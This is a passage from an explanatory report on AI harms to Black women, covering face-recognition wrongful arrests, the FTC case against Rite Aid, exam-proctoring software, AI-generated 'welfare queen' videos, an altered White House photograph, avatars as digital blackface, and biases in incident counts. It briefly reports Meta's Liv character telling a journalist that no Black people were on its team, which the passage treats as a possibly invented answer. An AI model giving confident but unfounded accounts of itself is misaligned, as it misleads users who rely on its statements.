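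According to the lawyer, an officer at the detention centre compared Crutchfield with a picture and told her she had to admit it looked like her. She asked, "Because I’m fat and I’m Black?" The lawyer also says the police released her only after she gave her fingerprints and DNA.

If the police are right, officers mistook one Black woman for another by looking at a picture, so the harm was not algorithmic. In that case, a rule that restricts only face recognition would not have protected her.

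### A pharmacy chain, a skating rink and an exam

Private companies also use face recognition, and they can turn people away without a warrant. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair business practices, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using the technology recklessly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. Rite Aid had built a database of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, often from poor-quality pictures. When the system found a supposed match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, and some employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

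The FTC said Rite Aid's face recognition system produced thousands of false matches. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distressed. False alerts were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops where it installed face recognition were in other areas. Even software with equal error rates would therefore have exposed more people of colour to false accusations. The figures are broken down by neighbourhood, so they do not include a rate for Black women.

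Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had only run a pilot in a limited number of shops and had ended it years earlier. It still accepted an order that banned it for five years from using face recognition for security and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had developed from them.

In July 2021 a skating rink in Livonia, near Detroit, turned away Lamya Robinson, a 14-year-old Black girl. Its software had matched her with someone banned after a fight, although Robinson said she had never been there before. The rink said the software had returned a 97% match, and apologised "if there was a mistake".

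That figure is a similarity score, not a probability, though staff could easily take it to mean a 97% chance that she was the banned girl. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 visitors are on the banned list and the software recognises both. If it also wrongly flags 5 of the other 998, only 2 of its 7 alerts (29%) are correct, however high the scores are. Robinson's case shows what happened when nobody checked further, but not whether the software would also have misidentified a white girl.

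The Dutch student Robin Pocornie complained that Proctorio, the software her university in Amsterdam used to monitor exams during the pandemic, had failed to detect her face until she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found her evidence strong enough to presume discrimination, which left it to the university to prove otherwise. In October 2023 the institute ruled that the university had done so, because the log data did not show that her skin colour had caused the problem and there were other possible explanations. But it also found that the university had discriminated by handling her complaint carelessly.

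The ruling is consistent with the Louisville study of a rival product, in which software detected darker-skinned students' faces less often. Software can work less well on average for darker-skinned students even when nobody can tell which interruptions in one student's exam resulted from this. This makes it hard for one person to prove bias through a complaint, particularly when the university and its supplier hold the logs.

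### Invented women claiming food aid

In late October 2025, a government shutdown in the United States threatened to interrupt food aid for about 42 million people. AI-generated videos spread online showing fictional women, many of them Black, shouting at shop workers or boasting about living off the taxpayer. One spoke of having seven children by seven fathers. People made some of the videos with Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Fox News's website published an article that treated several of the videos as real, and later rewrote it to say that AI appeared to have generated them.

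The videos revived the "welfare queen", a 1970s stereotype of a Black woman who grows rich on benefits. White people are the largest racial group among recipients of this aid. The harm was representational and fell on a group during a dispute over whether its members deserved food aid. No real woman was arrested or lost money because a camera misidentified her.

The makers did not publish their prompts, so it is unclear how much the model contributed to the stereotype. If somebody typed "an angry Black woman with seven children demands free food", the stereotype came from that person and the generator reproduced it. If the prompt was "a woman complains about losing her food aid", the generator added the stereotype by making her Black. Neither would be surprising. In 2022, Stable Diffusion gave most "poor" people dark skin, even when Bianchi and colleagues asked for white people. Researchers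 could measure how often the neutral prompt produces a Black woman by running it several hundred times.

This distinction affects the remedy, though it may matter little to the women whom the videos mock. Rebalancing the training data could change what a neutral prompt produces but would not stop someone from asking for the stereotype. Dealing with such requests would take a generator that blocks them, a label that stays on the video when people copy it, or an editor who checks before publishing.

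### An altered photograph from the White House

Nekima Levy Armstrong is a civil rights lawyer in Minneapolis and a former head of the city's NAACP branch. On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested her over a protest in a St Paul church where one of the pastors was an official of the immigration enforcement agency. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looks calm as an agent leads her away. The White House soon posted what looked like the same photograph, except that she was sobbing and her skin was darker.

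Journalists laid one picture over the other and found that the people and the background lined up. A White House spokesman did not deny the change and wrote, "The memes will continue." Her lawyer said she had been composed throughout.

This case comes close to pure misuse. Somebody chose to alter a real woman's face, and a government account showed the result to millions of people without a label. The picture removed the dignity she had shown, and anyone who saw only that version got a false impression of how she had behaved. She was also facing criminal charges, and potential jurors may have seen the picture.

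The darker skin is harder to explain. The person who made the picture may have asked for it, or the editing software may have changed the skin while adding the tears, and one image is not enough to tell which. A researcher could ask several image editors to make calm Black and white women in photographs appear to cry, then measure whether their skin changes. If only the Black women's skin became darker, the software would have added its own bias to the user's misuse.

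### Avatars and digital blackface

An avatar can draw objections even when it is not hostile and does not misrepresent anyone. *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026) reports a backlash in November 2026 against a lifelike avatar with the appearance, expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman. Digital blackface is the use of a Black person's image, voice or manner online by people or companies who are not Black. The name refers to minstrel shows, in which white performers darkened their faces and imitated Black people for money.

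An earlier example is Liv, an AI character that Meta created for its social networks and described as a proud Black queer mother of two. In January 2025, the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv who had created it, and it replied that there were no Black people on the team. Many users complained, and Meta deleted Liv along with its other characters. The company said they had been part of an old experiment and that a fault had prevented people from blocking them.

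Liv's answer is weak evidence about who was on the team, because a language model has no reliable knowledge of the people who built it and may have produced a plausible reply to a pointed question. But the objection does not depend on that answer. A company invented a Black woman's life story and used it to keep people on its site, without having to pay or listen to an actual Black woman.

There is a case for offering Black avatars, since a company that offered only white ones would be erasing Black women, and some Black customers may want an avatar that looks like them. That case is strongest when a Black woman has consented to the use of her face and voice, is paid and can withdraw, and weakest when a company takes mannerisms from many people's videos and credits none of them. Even if an actress consented and was paid well, the avatar based on her could still be loud and sassy because its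 designers expect a Black woman to be. Judging that would require comparing its behaviour with that of the company's other avatars.

### How cases come to notice

When Woodruff sued in August 2023, the ACLU counted her as the sixth person to report a false accusation based on police face recognition. All six were Black, and she was the first woman. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that a Washington Post investigation had confirmed eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, and that seven of the people arrested were Black. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests by June 2026.

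These counts show that wrongful arrests have happened repeatedly and in several states. The Post also found a common cause, which was that some officers treated the software's suggestions as facts. One report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". But the figure of seven out of eight doesn't measure how much more likely the software is to misidentify a Black person. Detroit accounted for three of the first six cases. Most of its residents are Black, and its police have used face recognition almost entirely to look for Black men, so most people misidentified there would have been Black even if the software had worked equally well for everyone.

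The same reasoning explains why most people on the list are men, although tests have found more false matches for Black women. Suppose that police run 1,000 searches for Black men and 50 for Black women, and that 1% of the searches for men and 10% of those for women lead to an innocent person. Ten men and five women would be wrongly identified. The risk per search would be ten times as high for women, but a list of cases would make the problem seem to affect mainly men.

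A case also has to meet several conditions before anyone can count it. The police must disclose that they used face recognition, and many defendants never learn this. The person has to be able to prove her innocence, as Lipps did with bank records and Woodruff with her pregnancy, and she usually needs a lawyer. A reporter also has to take an interest. Someone who accepts a plea bargain after a false match does not appear on any list. Jalil Richardson's three months in jail for a car theft in Florida became news partly because he was the second man to accuse the same sheriff's office, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*.

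Press coverage can distort comparisons between groups as well as the total number of cases. Suppose there were 20 wrongful arrests of Black people and 20 of white people. If reporters covered half of the first group because the stories fit a known pattern, but only a quarter of the second, two-thirds of the published cases would involve Black people. Cases involving Black women could instead be underrepresented if editors overlook them, as the theory of intersectional invisibility predicts. The published cases alone cannot show which effect is larger.

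Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm from AI systems, mostly depend on news coverage and so have the same gaps. They are useful for finding cases and new kinds of failure. Their totals can rise because systems cause more harm, more people use them, or reporters take more interest. The totals also depend on what each database counts. Crutchfield's arrest belongs in a database of allegations but not in one of confirmed errors, and an entry written when Woodruff sued would need an update to record that she lost.

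Calculating how often face recognition misidentifies people also requires records of the searches that caused no scandal. Detroit's settlement with Williams could provide some of these records because it requires an audit of every case since February 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
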